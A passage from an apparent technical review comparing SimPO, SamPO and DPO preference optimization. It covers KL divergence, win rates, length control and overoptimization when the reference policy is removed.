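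Meng and colleagues varied β for SimPO on the fine-tuned Mistral model and measured the KL divergence on held-out chosen responses. The divergence stayed fairly small, and a smaller β could raise both the divergence and the win rate. That is consistent with the part of the overoptimization curve where win rate rises with divergence, but a few values of β on one model can't show where the win rate starts to fall. In other settings, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, a β as large as 10 worked better.

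In experiments that varied SimPO's target margin γ, the win rate rose and then fell as γ increased, while the implicit reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly and the chosen responses became less probable. SimPO can therefore overoptimize in the same sense as DPO, with a training metric that keeps improving after quality has started to decline.

The paper that introduced SamPO reports rising scores and stable answer lengths over three epochs on UltraFeedback, while DPO's answers kept getting longer. But on MultiPref, SamPO moved further from the reference policy than DPO did, so a method that controls length doesn't necessarily control drift. Multiplying the divergence per token by the average length gives about 18.5 nats per answer for SamPO and 12.7 for DPO with the smaller model, and 8.4 and 6.8 with the larger one.

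The clearest evidence that removing the reference policy is risky comes from online training. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning to train Pythia models on TL;DR with a token-averaged entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at every setting they report and never beat the fine-tuned model, while training with a KL penalty remained stable at a higher learning rate. They ran each online configuration only once. As a policy drifts, the KL penalty grows and limits the drift, but the entropy bonus also grows and rewards it. Offline SimPO avoids this particular problem because it never scores new responses. Çağatan and Akgün attribute its stability to the fixed data, the target margin and a suitable learning rate.
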